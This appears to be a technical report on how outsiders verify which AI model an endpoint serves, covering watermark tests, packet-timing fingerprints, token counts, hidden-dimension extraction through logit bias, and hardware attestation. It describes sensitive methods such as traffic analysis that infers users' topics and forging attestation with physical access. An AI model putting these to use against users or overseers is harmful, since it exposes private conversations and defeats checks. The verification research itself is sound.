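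Few customers can run this check themselves. Anthropic's text detector is in private preview, open to groups such as regulators, journalists and independent researchers, and to selected companies that must check their own Claude output.

An outsider without the key can sometimes tell whether an endpoint uses a green list. *Watermark Claims Under Test* describes a test for this that Gloaguen and colleagues published in 2025. The verifier makes the model choose between several words, and varies both the last few tokens before the choice and the earlier text. A green list depends only on the last few tokens. If the verifier tries ten different earlier texts, and one set of last tokens makes a word less likely with all ten while another set never does, the endpoint is probably using a watermark.

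*Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) explains how the test can give wrong results. The test works only if the model is about equally likely to produce each of the words, and if the varied ending includes every token that the green list depends on. It can miss a watermark because some watermarks switch off when a context repeats. It can also give a false positive, since a model without a watermark may still be more likely to produce a word after a certain ending.

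### Tracing text and training data

Watermarks are more useful for tracing where a text came from. An investigator who finds a network of fake news articles can run them through each developer's detector and learn whose model probably helped write them. If developers used a separate key for each model, the detectors could also identify the specific model. A regulator that held the keys could then recognize text from a model that the developer had never released. Testing 19 keys instead of one would make a false match up to 19 times as likely, but using longer texts could offset that risk.

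A watermark can also help show that one model was trained on another's output. A model trained on a large amount of marked text may pick up a faint preference for the words that the key favoured. With a green list, the verifier can collect new text from the suspect model and count the green tokens. If 51% of the tokens are green instead of the expected 50%, z reaches 4 after about 40,000 tokens. This would not prove that the developer copied the other model deliberately, because marked text is spreading across the web and a developer could train on some of it by accident.

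### The European duty to mark AI output

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that came onto the market on or after that date. Providers of older systems had until 2 December 2026 to comply, a deadline set by the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page gives the same two dates.

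The code, published on 10 June 2026, is voluntary. According to the European Commission, companies that sign it can rely on its measures to show that they comply, while others have to show that their own methods are adequate. By 18 November, 266 organizations had signed, according to the Commission's list. The 103 that had signed the section for providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

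Signatories to the code must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). Some critics argue that watermarking makes AI writing worse by influencing word choice. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts, which is why the code sets a threshold (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, summarizes the dispute). The criticism fits green lists, which change the odds of each word, better than it fits SynthID-Text.

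Providers must also offer a detector, in principle free of charge, and give regulators, journalists and independent researchers unlimited free access. According to the law firm PLMJ, the code limits access to detectors for free-form text to specialists because these detectors are less reliable. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their detectors work together, for instance through a shared detector or a common interface that forwards each query to the right one. A verifier with an unidentified text would then not have to try each company's detector in turn.

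The Digital Omnibus also strengthens enforcement. Under the final text from the Council of the EU (2026), the AI Office is the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Its officials may enter the company's business premises in the EU and examine or copy relevant data, so they could check whether the marking software is running. But the marking duty only requires AI output to be detectable as AI-generated, so an operator that secretly replaced one marked model with another would still comply.

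## Clues from network traffic, timing and API metadata

Most of the tests described so far rely on what a model writes. An endpoint also reveals information through how fast it answers, how it packages the answers for the network and what data it sends alongside the text, such as the billed token count. Some of these clues are visible even to someone who can't read the answers.

### Packet sizes and intervals

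Chatbots usually stream their answers, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. The server encrypts each piece and sends it over the network in packets. Encryption hides the words but barely changes the length of the message. Anyone who can watch the connection, such as an internet provider, can still see each packet's size, arrival time and direction. If every message has 100 bytes of fixed overhead, for example, the tokens "The", " patient" and " slept" produce packets of 103, 108 and 106 bytes.

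If packet i arrives at time t_i, the interval before the next one is

Δt_i = t_(i+1) − t_i

When each packet carries one token, the interval between packets is roughly the time the model takes to produce a token, which depends on the model's size and design. *LLMs Have Rhythm* (Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) timed 16 open-weight models with 1 to 9 billion weights on the same graphics chip. The average interval ranged from 2.9 milliseconds for Llama 3.2 1B to 9.9 milliseconds for Gemma 2 9B.

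Sending the answers over the internet blurs these differences. With the models in Qatar and the client in Sweden, the average interval rose to between 57 and 176 milliseconds, and the standard deviation was larger than the average for every model. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be two models' average intervals and σ₁ and σ₂ their standard deviations. If the intervals are independent, the number a verifier needs from each model for the gap between the averages to reach three standard errors is

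n = 9(σ₁² + σ₂²) / (μ₁ − μ₂)²

For Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, this comes to about 32 intervals on the machine itself and about 2,400 over the internet. Even then, the comparison works only if the network delays both models equally.

### Recognizing a model in encrypted traffic

Alhazbi and colleagues trained a neural network to identify models from 36 statistics calculated for each half-second of traffic, including how regular the intervals were and how packet size related to timing. The training data was about 3,000 seconds of traffic from each of ten commercial models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The network's F1 score, which penalizes both wrong identifications and missed ones, was 85% on traffic from a different day and 74% on traffic from a network in a different country. It was 71% on traffic sent through a virtual private network (VPN), which relays traffic through another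 server. Many of the errors confused models from the same company, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o. This is a serious weakness for a verifier who suspects that a company is serving its cheaper model under the name of its expensive one.

In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) reported much higher accuracy. They sent 60 prompts to each of ten open-weight models 100 times, and their classifier identified the right model 97.7% of the time. With 20 models, its accuracy was 92.2%, compared with 48.8% for a simpler set of 35 statistics. The best clues came from bursts, which are runs of consecutive packets going in the same direction. Burst statistics alone gave 94.2% accuracy in one test, compared with 95.7% for all the statistics together. The total amount of data in the answers gave only 23.1% accuracy.

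The conditions were also easier, however, because the models ran on the researchers' own server and the classifier only had to choose among models it had been trained on. Some of the signal may come from the serving software. For any one model, the smallest burst in an answer was nearly always the same size, and the ten models had eight different sizes between them. A fixed record attached to each answer, such as one containing the model's name, could cause this. Pouryousef and colleagues therefore describe the pattern as a fingerprint of the whole serving system. The pattern can distinguish a Qwen model from a version with further training in science, but a change in it doesn't show that the weights have changed.

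A verifier who is also a customer can time the answers to their own requests without analysing encrypted packets. Traffic analysis is mainly useful for identifying the model behind someone else's conversation.

### Honest changes that alter the rhythm

Hardware can affect the intervals between tokens more than the choice of model does. When Alhazbi and colleagues ran the same 16 models on a CPU, each token took 20 to 140 milliseconds, about ten times as long as on a GPU. They suggest recalibrating the classifier whenever the hardware changes, but an outside verifier rarely knows when that happens, and an operator such as Anthropic runs its models on several kinds of chip at once. Servers also batch many customers' requests, so a model may slow down when the service is busy.

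Speculative decoding changes the rhythm in a different way. In its common form, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one step, keeping the draft up to the first mistake and then adding a token of its own. If the small model drafts k tokens and each is right with probability a, independently of the others, the average number of tokens per step is

(1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

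With four drafted tokens, the large model outputs an average of 3.4 tokens per step when a, the chance that it accepts each drafted token, is 80%, and 1.9 when a is 50%. It therefore sends bigger groups of tokens when the text is predictable. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues, 2024) found a correlation of 0.75 between packet size and the number of tokens per step. If an operator turns on speculative decoding to save time, the traffic outsiders see will change even though the operator still serves the same large model.

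Operators can also hide the pattern by padding packets with meaningless data or by sending several tokens together. Wei and colleagues tested these defences against a classifier that guessed which question a user had asked. Grouping tokens reduced its accuracy by up to 50%. Random padding reduced it by 70% but made the packets' contents up to 8.7 times as large. Padding every packet to the same size reduced it by 98% but increased the size of the contents 230-fold. According to *NetEcho* (2025), Cloudflare padded all its traffic, while OpenAI and some others padded only their chatbot websites and had their APIs send several tokens in each packet instead.

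Neither Alhazbi and colleagues nor Pouryousef and colleagues measured how often a change of chips or software would look like a substitution when the model had stayed the same. Until someone measures this, a change in timing is a reason to run other tests but weak grounds for an accusation.

### Token counts and the tokenizer

Many APIs report how many tokens a prompt contained, because customers pay by the token. The count depends on the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, and different model families often use different tokenizers. It also includes any hidden system prompt. If T(u) is the number of tokens in the customer's text u and T(s_A) the number in endpoint A's hidden text, then A reports

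count_A(u) = T(s_A) + T(u)

For two endpoints with the same tokenizer, T(u) cancels out:

count_A(u) − count_B(u) = T(s_A) − T(s_B)

The difference is then the same for every text, provided that neither endpoint changes its hidden text.

Token counts helped identify Ox Alpha, a free model that appeared on OpenRouter on 20 August 2026 without its developer's name. Xi (2026), in *Auditing Anonymous AI Models*, compared its counts with those of other models. Ox Alpha's counts were always 75 tokens higher than those of two models in the GLM series from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. On 26 August Zhipu AI confirmed that Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash, and a comparison with the newly public model gave the same result.

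| Prompt | Ox Alpha | GLM-5.3-Flash | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, Chinese | 102 | 27 | 75 |
| Short, English | 102 | 27 | 75 |
| Long, Chinese | 198 | 123 | 75 |
| Long, English | 197 | 122 | 75 |

Short prompts alone would have misled the verifier, because an unrelated model, Step-3.7-Flash, also differed from Ox Alpha by 75 tokens on those prompts. Over the full set, the difference ranged from 69 to 77 tokens.

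The token counts could not distinguish GLM-5.2 from GLM-5.3, so Xi also compared the models' published settings. Of 422 entries in OpenRouter's catalogue, 48 accepted the same length of text as Ox Alpha, and six of those also had the same maximum answer length. Only Ox Alpha itself and two entries in the GLM line, one of them GLM-5.3, also had the same settings for step-by-step reasoning. Xi took the measurements three days before the announcement but did not publicly register a prediction, and other users had already reported the gap of 75 tokens. Ox Alpha is also the only anonymous model on which Xi has tested the whole procedure and had the result confirmed.

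Chen (2026), in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, tested the same kind of clue on 24 pairs of endpoints. For each pair, Chen sent 30 texts to both endpoints and calculated the share of texts with the most common difference between the two token counts. A cut-off of 72.5% perfectly separated related from unrelated models in the first 12 pairs. Only six of the other 12 pairs gave enough data, because some endpoints limited or refused requests and others left out the counts. Among those six, the cut-off correctly classified both unrelated pairs but only two of the four related ones. Qwen3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8 27B failed the test despite belonging to the same family, because the most common difference covered just 54% of the texts.

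Different models can also produce the same token counts. Ministral 3B and Ministral 8B matched on every text, so an outsider could not use token counts to detect a host that sold the larger model and served the smaller one. Token counts are more useful for detecting a switch to another model family. When Xi simulated a change from GLM-5.3 to a Kimi model, the difference from the reference counts rose from 0 to between 71 and 73.

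All of this assumes the operator reports honest token counts. In two experiments, Xi replaced a Kimi model's counts with those expected from GLM-5.3, and the model passed the token test as GLM-5.3 both times. The deception was discovered only because the model said it was Kimi when asked. Asking is unreliable because a model may not give a credible answer. Users tried about 300 times to get Ox Alpha to identify itself, and it never did so credibly.

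### Error messages and the Cursor case

An API's responses often contain a field with the model's name, and its error messages may follow a particular company's format. A reseller that passes on another provider's error message unedited can reveal where it sent the request. Xi uses error messages and refusals only to support other evidence and gives no accuracy figures for them. The operator can change both, as it can the model's name.

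In March 2026, an unchanged internal model identifier exposed the origin of Composer 2, a well-known programming model from Cursor. Cursor had launched it without mentioning that it was built on another company's model. According to the blog post *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2*, a developer found the identifier in the API, and it pointed to Kimi, a series of open-weight models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Yulun Du, Moonshot's head of pretraining, tested Composer 2's tokenizer and reported that it was identical to Kimi's. Du concluded that Composer 2 was "almost certainly the result of further fine-tuning of our model" and asked why Cursor was not respecting the licence.

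Neither clue was conclusive, because an identifier can be out of date or wrong, and a company can use another model's tokenizer without using its weights. Together, though, they made a strong case. eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor then confirmed Kimi K2.5 was the base. Cursor's Lee Robinson wrote that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model had gone into the base, and the rest into Cursor's own training. Outsiders can't check that figure from the API. Co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss" not to have mentioned Kimi, in a post quoted by Dataconomy.

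The clues correctly indicated the model's origin but could not settle the licence complaint. Kimi's official account said that Cursor had used the model through an authorized commercial partnership with the hosting company Fireworks AI. The later Composer 2.5 is also based on Kimi K2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

### Measuring a model's hidden dimension

Operators can rename a model easily, but its output probabilities contain a trace of its internal structure. Just before choosing a token, a language model has reduced the text so far to a list h of d numbers, where d is the model's hidden dimension. It multiplies h by a table of weights W, with one row for each token in the vocabulary, to get the raw scores:

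z = W h

The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, while d is usually a few thousand. Every list of scores is therefore a mixture of the same d columns of W. In a toy model with four tokens and d = 2, the columns might be (1, 0, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 1, −1). If h is (2, 3), the scores are

2 × (1, 0, 2, 1) + 3 × (0, 1, 1, −1) = (2, 3, 7, −1)

A different prompt changes the 2 and the 3 but not the columns. After collecting two independent lists of scores, a verifier could write every later list as a combination of them, and so work out that d is 2. For a real model, the verifier puts the lists side by side in a matrix Q. If H is the matrix of the corresponding hidden lists, then

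Q = W H, so rank(Q) ≤ d

The rank is the number of independent columns, and it normally stops growing at d. Rounding errors make the exact rank hard to determine, so the verifier looks for a sharp drop in the matrix's singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, applied this to OpenAI's models. The API returned log probabilities for only the five likeliest tokens, but it also let customers add a bonus B to the raw score of any token they chose. By giving the bonus to token i, they could push it into the top five alongside a reference token R. If y_i and y_R are the two log probabilities the API then returns,

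z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B

Repeating this across the vocabulary recovers all the scores relative to R. The researchers found hidden dimensions of 1,024 for OpenAI's ada model and 2,048 for babbage, for $1 and $2 respectively. They also measured two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed all the results but asked them not to publish the GPT-3.5 dimensions.

In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) collected nearly 6,000 lists of probabilities from GPT-3.5 Turbo. The singular values of the resulting matrix dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650, which suggested an embedding size in that range. The researchers guessed that the true size was 4,096, because developers often choose powers of two and faulty outputs would inflate the estimate.

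A verifier can use the hidden dimension to rule models out. If the declared model has a hidden dimension of 4,096 and the endpoint's outputs show 2,048, the endpoint is running a different model. A match is weak evidence, because many models have the same dimension. The set of all scores that W can produce is far more specific to a model. Finlayson and colleagues took an output from one training checkpoint of a small open-weight model and found that it fitted that checkpoint's set but not those of the checkpoints before and after it. They suggest interpreting changes at an endpoint as follows.

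| Scores for the same prompt | Set of possible scores | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No update |
| Changed | Same | New hidden prompt, or fine-tuning that left W alone |
| Changed | Changed in a few directions | Fine-tuning with a small add-on to the weights |
| Changed | Changed throughout | Full fine-tuning |

Few outsiders can still use the method. After Carlini and colleagues warned the companies, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) proposes a related test, which checks whether a model's outputs lie on a particular high-dimensional ellipse. This test also needs log probabilities, and according to the paper, OpenAI was by then the only major commercial provider offering them, for just a handful of models. A regulator could demand full probabilities from an operator,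 but would still have to verify that they came from the model serving the public.

### What an observer at the network edge can see

Suppose an agency wants to know which AI services a contractor uses. Equipment placed where the contractor's network connects to the internet can record the address of every outside server that the contractor's computers contact. It can often record the server's name too, because computers usually look up names before connecting. A log of these connections can show that someone is calling OpenAI's API, how often, and how much data goes each way.

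The log reveals much less about the model. All requests to OpenRouter go to the same service, whichever of its hundreds of models the customer chooses. Requests to a large cloud platform may not even reveal that the customer is using AI. Timing and packet sizes could in principle narrow down the choice, but the classifiers described above had to choose among at most 20 models. If the contractor agrees to decrypt its staff's traffic at the edge of its network, the observer can read the model name in each request, though this is only the name the service uses for the model.

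A VPN hides the traffic's final destination from an observer, but *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) notes that the traffic often keeps a recognizable pattern.

When a model runs on the contractor's own machines, the observer sees no traffic from its use, because prompts and answers stay inside the network. Monitoring at the network's edge might record the download of the weights, a very large file, but only if monitoring was already running and the file came over the network. This gap matters most for open-weight models and internal deployment.

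A verifier needs access to the machines to find such models. Alhazbi and colleagues describe an earlier method that recognized families of models from a device's memory use, with an average accuracy of 92%. That method requires monitoring software on the device. In a data centre, inspectors could instead tap the internal network or measure the power that the chips draw.

### The cost to users' privacy

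The signals that identify a model can also reveal what people are discussing with it. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or trained classifiers to recognize conversations on a chosen topic from packet sizes and timing alone. Across 28 models, the classifiers often scored above 98% on a measure where 100% is perfect. Precision stayed high even with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on the topic, and the method also worked on services that group tokens.

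Wei and colleagues studied medical chatbots that used speculative decoding. An observer who already had a list of 50 possible questions could use packet sizes to identify which one a user had asked. At a low temperature, this worked 78% to 100% of the time, depending on the type of speculative decoding. When the observer had to train on other questions about common diseases, accuracy in recovering the disease or symptoms fell to between 20% and 40%, still well above guessing. Pouryousef and colleagues used the answer's traffic to identify which of six kinds of task a user had set, such as summarizing or writing code, and were right 67% of the time.

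A verifier who records all of an organization's traffic to find out which models it uses also collects clues about employees' health questions and unfinished projects. Encrypting the traffic or keeping only packet sizes and times does not remove this risk, because classifiers infer topics from these. A verifier who only needs to check a particular endpoint can avoid the problem by sending their own test requests. If a regulator asked operators to leave traffic unpadded so that inspectors could recognize the models, internet providers could also more easily guess what users were asking.

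## Attestation by hardware and cloud providers

Attestation is a signed statement by hardware or a cloud provider about what software is running. It gives more direct evidence than tests on answers and traffic, which an operator can often evade if it recognizes them. Unlike those tests, it requires the operator's cooperation. Hardware attestation needs a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that isolates a program so that even the machine's administrators cannot read or alter it. Cai and colleagues found software tests unreliable and recommended such hardware as a practical way to rule out model substitution.

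### From a key in the chip to a signed report

The chip maker builds a secret key into every chip and issues a certificate for it. Software on the machine cannot read the key, but the chip can use it, or a key derived from it, to sign data. A valid signature shows that the data came from one of that maker's chips.

When a protected environment starts, the chip hashes the software that is about to run. Engineers call these hashes measurements. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, describes systems that also record software loaded later, in a register that programs can add to but not reset. For each new component c, the register's value R typically changes as follows:

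R_new = H(R_old ‖ H(c))

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings. The final value depends on every component and the order in which they loaded, so a program that loads last cannot erase the record of what loaded before it.

The verifier then sends the machine a random number. The chip signs a report containing this number and the measurements. The random number prevents an operator from replaying an old report made when the machine ran the right software. The verifier checks that the signature traces back to the chip maker, that the random number is the one it sent, and that the measurements match the expected values.

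If the software is open source and its build is reproducible, meaning that the same source code always produces the same file, the verifier can compute the expected values independently. The verifier can also compute them from a public copy of the finished program. With closed software, the developer has to supply the values, and Imamura points out that a match then proves only that "something with this digest is running".

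The last step ties the report to the user's connection, because a genuine report from one machine doesn't help if another machine answers the user's requests. The protected environment creates a pair of encryption keys when it starts. It keeps the secret key in protected memory and includes the public key in the signed report, as Tinfoil's *How to verify* explains. The user's software encrypts its requests with that public key, so other machines can forward the requests but not read them.

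Attestation has a big advantage over sampling when a host might send only some requests to a different model. API-TAIL needed hundreds of requests to detect a host that diverted 10% of them, and often failed. With attestation, the user's software can check every connection before it sends anything. The verifier still has to read the attested program, since it could contain code that forwards some requests to another model.

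### What a GPU report contains

Language models do most of their computing on GPUs, so a report from the main processor (the CPU) is not enough. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode with its own attestation. Each of these GPUs has a device identity fused into the hardware and can sign measurements of its firmware and configuration, according to *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026).

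*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes how a verifier checks a GPU's attestation report. The report contains the driver and firmware versions and 64 records, each with the hash of one component. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's signed lists of accepted values for those versions and compares them with the records. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the result includes the two version numbers and whether the records matched.

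A GPU's attestation report does not identify the language model it is running. Two GPUs with the same driver and firmware can produce matching measurements while one runs Llama and the other runs Qwen. The verifier also needs the CPU's report, which covers the rest of the software, and a way to link it to the GPU's report.

Tinfoil, a company that sells access to open-weight models on confidential GPUs, links the CPU and GPU attestations during start-up. Its measured software checks every GPU's attestation and aborts if one fails, according to Tinfoil's *Attestation architecture*. A customer who verifies the CPU report therefore also verifies the GPUs indirectly. Intel offers a service that checks both kinds of report, but it forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA and returns no result if NVIDIA's service is down.

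### Bringing the weights into the report

Ordinary attestation covers only the software that runs the model. The CPU measures this software at start-up, before the server loads the weights from disk. An operator could therefore pass attestation by using the right serving program, even if it loads the wrong weights.

Tinfoil (2026) closes this gap with a commitment, a short published value that fixes the weights. Its tool cuts the weights into blocks of 4 kilobytes and hashes each one. It packs 128 hashes into a new block, hashes that block, and repeats the process until a single root hash of 32 bytes remains. For a model of 140 gigabytes, four rounds of packing reduce about 34 million blocks to one. The extra storage is

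1/128 + 1/128² + 1/128³ + … = 1/127 ≈ 0.8%

which matches the overhead that Tinfoil measured.

The root hash goes into a configuration file, and the CPU includes that file's hash in its start-up measurement. Whenever the server reads a block of weights, the operating system hashes the block and checks it against the root. If a single bit is wrong, the server gets an error instead of the data. The attestation therefore shows that the machine cannot load any other weights from that disk, although the CPU never measures the weights themselves.

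Anyone can download the same public model, run Tinfoil's open-source tool on it and compare the resulting root hash with the attested one. This comparison also detects a quantized file, which tests on output text mostly miss. But serving software can round weights after loading them, so the verifier also has to confirm that the measured configuration fixes the precision.

| Part of the system | How Tinfoil covers it | What the verifier compares it with |
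|---|---|---|
| CPU | Signature on the report | The chip maker's certificates |
| GPU firmware and mode | Check by measured software at start-up | NVIDIA's accepted values |
| Firmware, operating system and settings | Hashes in the CPU report | A public log of releases |
| Weights | Root hash in the measured settings | A hash of the published model |
| Choice of machine for each request | A router with its own attestation | The same public log |

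The router in the last row matters because Tinfoil serves many models. The router's program contains a fixed list that assigns each model to a public code repository, and it forwards requests only to machines whose measurements match the latest release in the requested model's repository. If Tinfoil changed the list, the router's measurement would change too.

With these checks, loading the weights from a fast disk for the first time takes about 80% longer, but the checks add no overhead once the weights are in the GPU's memory. Tinfoil wrote that it had not seen any other provider offer a guarantee this strong.

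### Apple's public log

The best-known attested AI service is Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for an Apple device to process itself. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the original system, built on Apple's own chips. At start-up, each server's security chip allows only code signed by Apple to run. The server can then attest to the measurements of that code.

Apple publishes the measurements of every release in a public, append-only log, and it cannot remove an entry without detection. An iPhone encrypts its request only for servers whose measurements match a release in the log. To run any version of the software on users' requests, Apple must therefore either list its measurements publicly or find a way around the attestation. Apple also promises to publish the software itself within 90 days of a release entering the log.

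Apple designed the system to prove that it protects users' data, and its proof of which model is running is less complete. Model files get the same protection against tampering as the code. But Apple promises to publish only the operating system, applications and other executable programs, and doesn't mention the weights. An outsider can confirm that a server runs a listed release but can't tell how the model in it would score on a safety test.

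Outsiders also depend on Apple for much of the evidence. *PCC* (2024), an assessment by the security company Trail of Bits, called the guarantees limited because Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys". *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* adds that neither Apple nor Meta, which has a similar service, had fully reproducible builds. Researchers can still inspect Apple's finished programs, but they can't confirm that all of them were built from particular source code.

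In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, where it runs on NVIDIA GPUs and Intel CPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two additions that reduce reliance on any one company. For components that could leak user data, attestation relies on keys from at least two independent vendors. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the service. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

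### Evidence about closed weights

The developer of a closed model could also publish a root hash, since the hash reveals nothing useful about the weights. Customers could then check that they get the same weights every time. To know whether an auditor evaluated those weights, they also need someone to link the hash to the evaluation. The simplest way is for the auditor to compute the hash during the audit, which requires access to the weights.

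Imamura proposes a method for auditors who cannot access a model's weights. A public testing program runs inside a trusted execution environment, where it loads the secret weights and tests the model, for example on how well it resists malicious instructions. The program then issues a signed certificate with the score and a hash of the weights. Later, an open-source server loads the weights, computes their hash and adds it to its own attestation report. If the hashes match, the verifier knows that the model in service earned that score. Imamura's prototype only scanned a short program for security flaws, so nobody has yet shown the method working on a large language model.

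The developer could also run the test many times and show only the best result. If an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing a test, it has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. Imamura therefore advises verifiers to prescribe the test settings instead of accepting whatever certificates a developer presents. A regulator could also ask for a record of every run.

### The measured slowdown

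In confidential mode, the machine encrypts data that moves between the CPU and the GPU, and between GPUs. The resulting slowdown depends heavily on the chips and the software.

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, ran two models on a single H100, a GPU from 2022. With confidential mode on, the first token arrived 22% later for Mistral-7B and 28% later for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Total output fell from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second for the first model and from 994 to 820 for the second, which is a loss of 15% and 17%. (The paper's own figures of 17.7% and 21.1% express the same gaps as a share of the lower number.)

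*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found much smaller performance losses on the newer B200. A model with 229 billion weights ran about 1.5% slower on four GPUs and 3% slower on eight. But standard serving software with default settings ran 30% to 40% slower. Training on eight GPUs was 10% to 13% slower because the GPUs exchange so much data.

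The large losses come mainly from sending commands from the CPU to the GPU. Each command takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode, and a model may need well over a hundred per token. In one test with 181 commands per step, a step took 6,358 microseconds in confidential mode and 2,644 without it. When the software recorded the whole step in advance and sent it as one unit, the times fell to 2,589 and 2,500. *EnclaveX* (2026) also found on the H200 that the penalty shrank as the server handled longer prompts and more requests at once.

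Asad and Grunseid work at the company Confidential.ai, and they did not measure how long attestation itself takes. Still, their results suggest that an operator with recent NVIDIA chips and well-tuned software can't easily cite speed as a reason to refuse attestation. Rewriting the serving software may be a larger burden than the loss of speed.

### Releasing weights only to approved software

Attestation can also control who gets to run a model. A developer who wants to install a closed model on a customer's machines without letting the customer copy it can deliver the weights encrypted. A separate service then releases the key only to a machine that attests that it is running approved software.

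*Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, a draft standard for such arrangements. The manifest is a file that identifies the weights and lists the measurements of the serving software allowed to use them. The developer and the custodian, who runs the key service, both sign it. To get the key, a machine must answer a fresh challenge with an attestation report. The service then encrypts the key so that only the protected environment that produced the report can read it.

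Permission expires unless the machine renews it on schedule. If a renewal fails, the machine must stop serving the model and delete the key. In a demonstration, the service released the key to an approved version of the software and refused a modified one. The demonstration used made-up attestation data and a placeholder key, so it tested the rules but not the hardware. Software with an approved measurement can also be unsafe. If it has a function that exports the weights, attestation will not stop anyone from using that function.

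NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes a similar division of roles, in which the authority that releases the keys also keeps an audit record of the releases. A regulator could use such a record to learn which machines received a particular model, and when. The record would help most with models that the developer passes to others, because the developer keeps an unencrypted original and can run it anywhere without asking for a key.

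### The cloud company as a witness

Many operators rent their chips, and the company that rents them out has its own evidence about their use. To bill a customer, it needs to know who is paying, what kind of chips they use, how many, and for how long. It also knows which data centre the chips are in.

How much a cloud company knows about the model depends on the service it provides. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* distinguishes between renting out infrastructure, on which the model's owner builds a service, and selling inference, where the cloud company runs the service itself. A company that sells inference chooses which machine answers each request. Tinfoil's billing records, for instance, list the model, the time, the token counts and the attested machine that answered, but leave out the prompt and the answer. A verifier could compare such records with what the operator declared.

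A company that only rents out machines sees much less. It can observe network traffic, storage and power use, and on an ordinary machine a privileged administrator could read the customer's memory, including the weights. Confidential mode prevents this. Under NVIDIA's design, the cloud company can still switch the machine off or block its network, but it cannot access the weights or the decrypted memory. The encryption that protects a customer's secrets therefore also hides an undeclared model from the cloud company. A rule could offset this loss by requiring customers to send their attestation reports to the regulator.

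Know-your-customer rules would require cloud companies to check who their customers are. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed such a rule for foreign customers of American cloud companies. The companies would also have had to report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could be useful for cyberattacks. The department had not adopted the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it. Under the rule, the government would have learned who was renting the chips and about some training projects, but not which finished model a customer was running.

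A cloud company's attestation is weaker evidence when the company has a stake in the model. Google now hosts part of Apple's service, and Apple built the models for it using technology from Google's Gemini. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Google's Titan chip helps secure the start-up process there. Google and Apple have published an open-source version of the host software for this service, which outsiders can inspect. But when Google serves Gemini from its own cloud, it is both the host and the operator, so a regulator would need an independent source to check its records.

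### Trust in the chip maker

Attestation replaces trust in the operator with trust in the chip maker. According to *FlashProve-Next* (2026), which proposes a cryptographic alternative, the verifier has to rely on the maker's master keys, its firmware, and the chip's resistance to leaking secrets through indirect signals such as timing. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this dependence but need far more computing power.

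Outsiders can check only part of NVIDIA's design, so a verifier has to trust the rest. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* found that the system encrypted the contents of commands to the GPU but left some accompanying data exposed, which an attacker on the host could read and perhaps change. The researchers could not examine how NVIDIA's closed-source computing software handles its data. Their findings don't show that anyone can fake a model's identity.

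In 2025 and 2026 researchers showed that people with physical access to a server can use inexpensive equipment to extract its signing keys and then forge attestation reports. NVIDIA's documentation lists physical attacks among the threats that confidential computing does not protect against. This limit is acceptable to a bank worried about a dishonest administrator in a guarded data centre, but it is a serious problem for a regulator, because the operator it suspects may own the data centre and have physical access to the servers.

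Imamura therefore recommends that a neutral party host the machines, and suggests cloud companies with tightly controlled data centres. This works only if the cloud company has no interest in the result. Apple takes further precautions with its own servers, photographing their components in high resolution before sealing the servers and having an outside observer monitor the checks when the servers arrive at the data centre.

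### If signatures become forgeable

Attestation is only as secure as the digital signatures it relies on. NVIDIA's (2025) documentation for its network devices lists P-384, an older method based on elliptic curves, for their attestation signatures. P-384 is not one of the newer US post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Anyone who learned to forge these signatures could produce a valid-looking report for any software without access to a chip. Replacing the signature method would also be harder than updating a website, because the master keys are part of the hardware.

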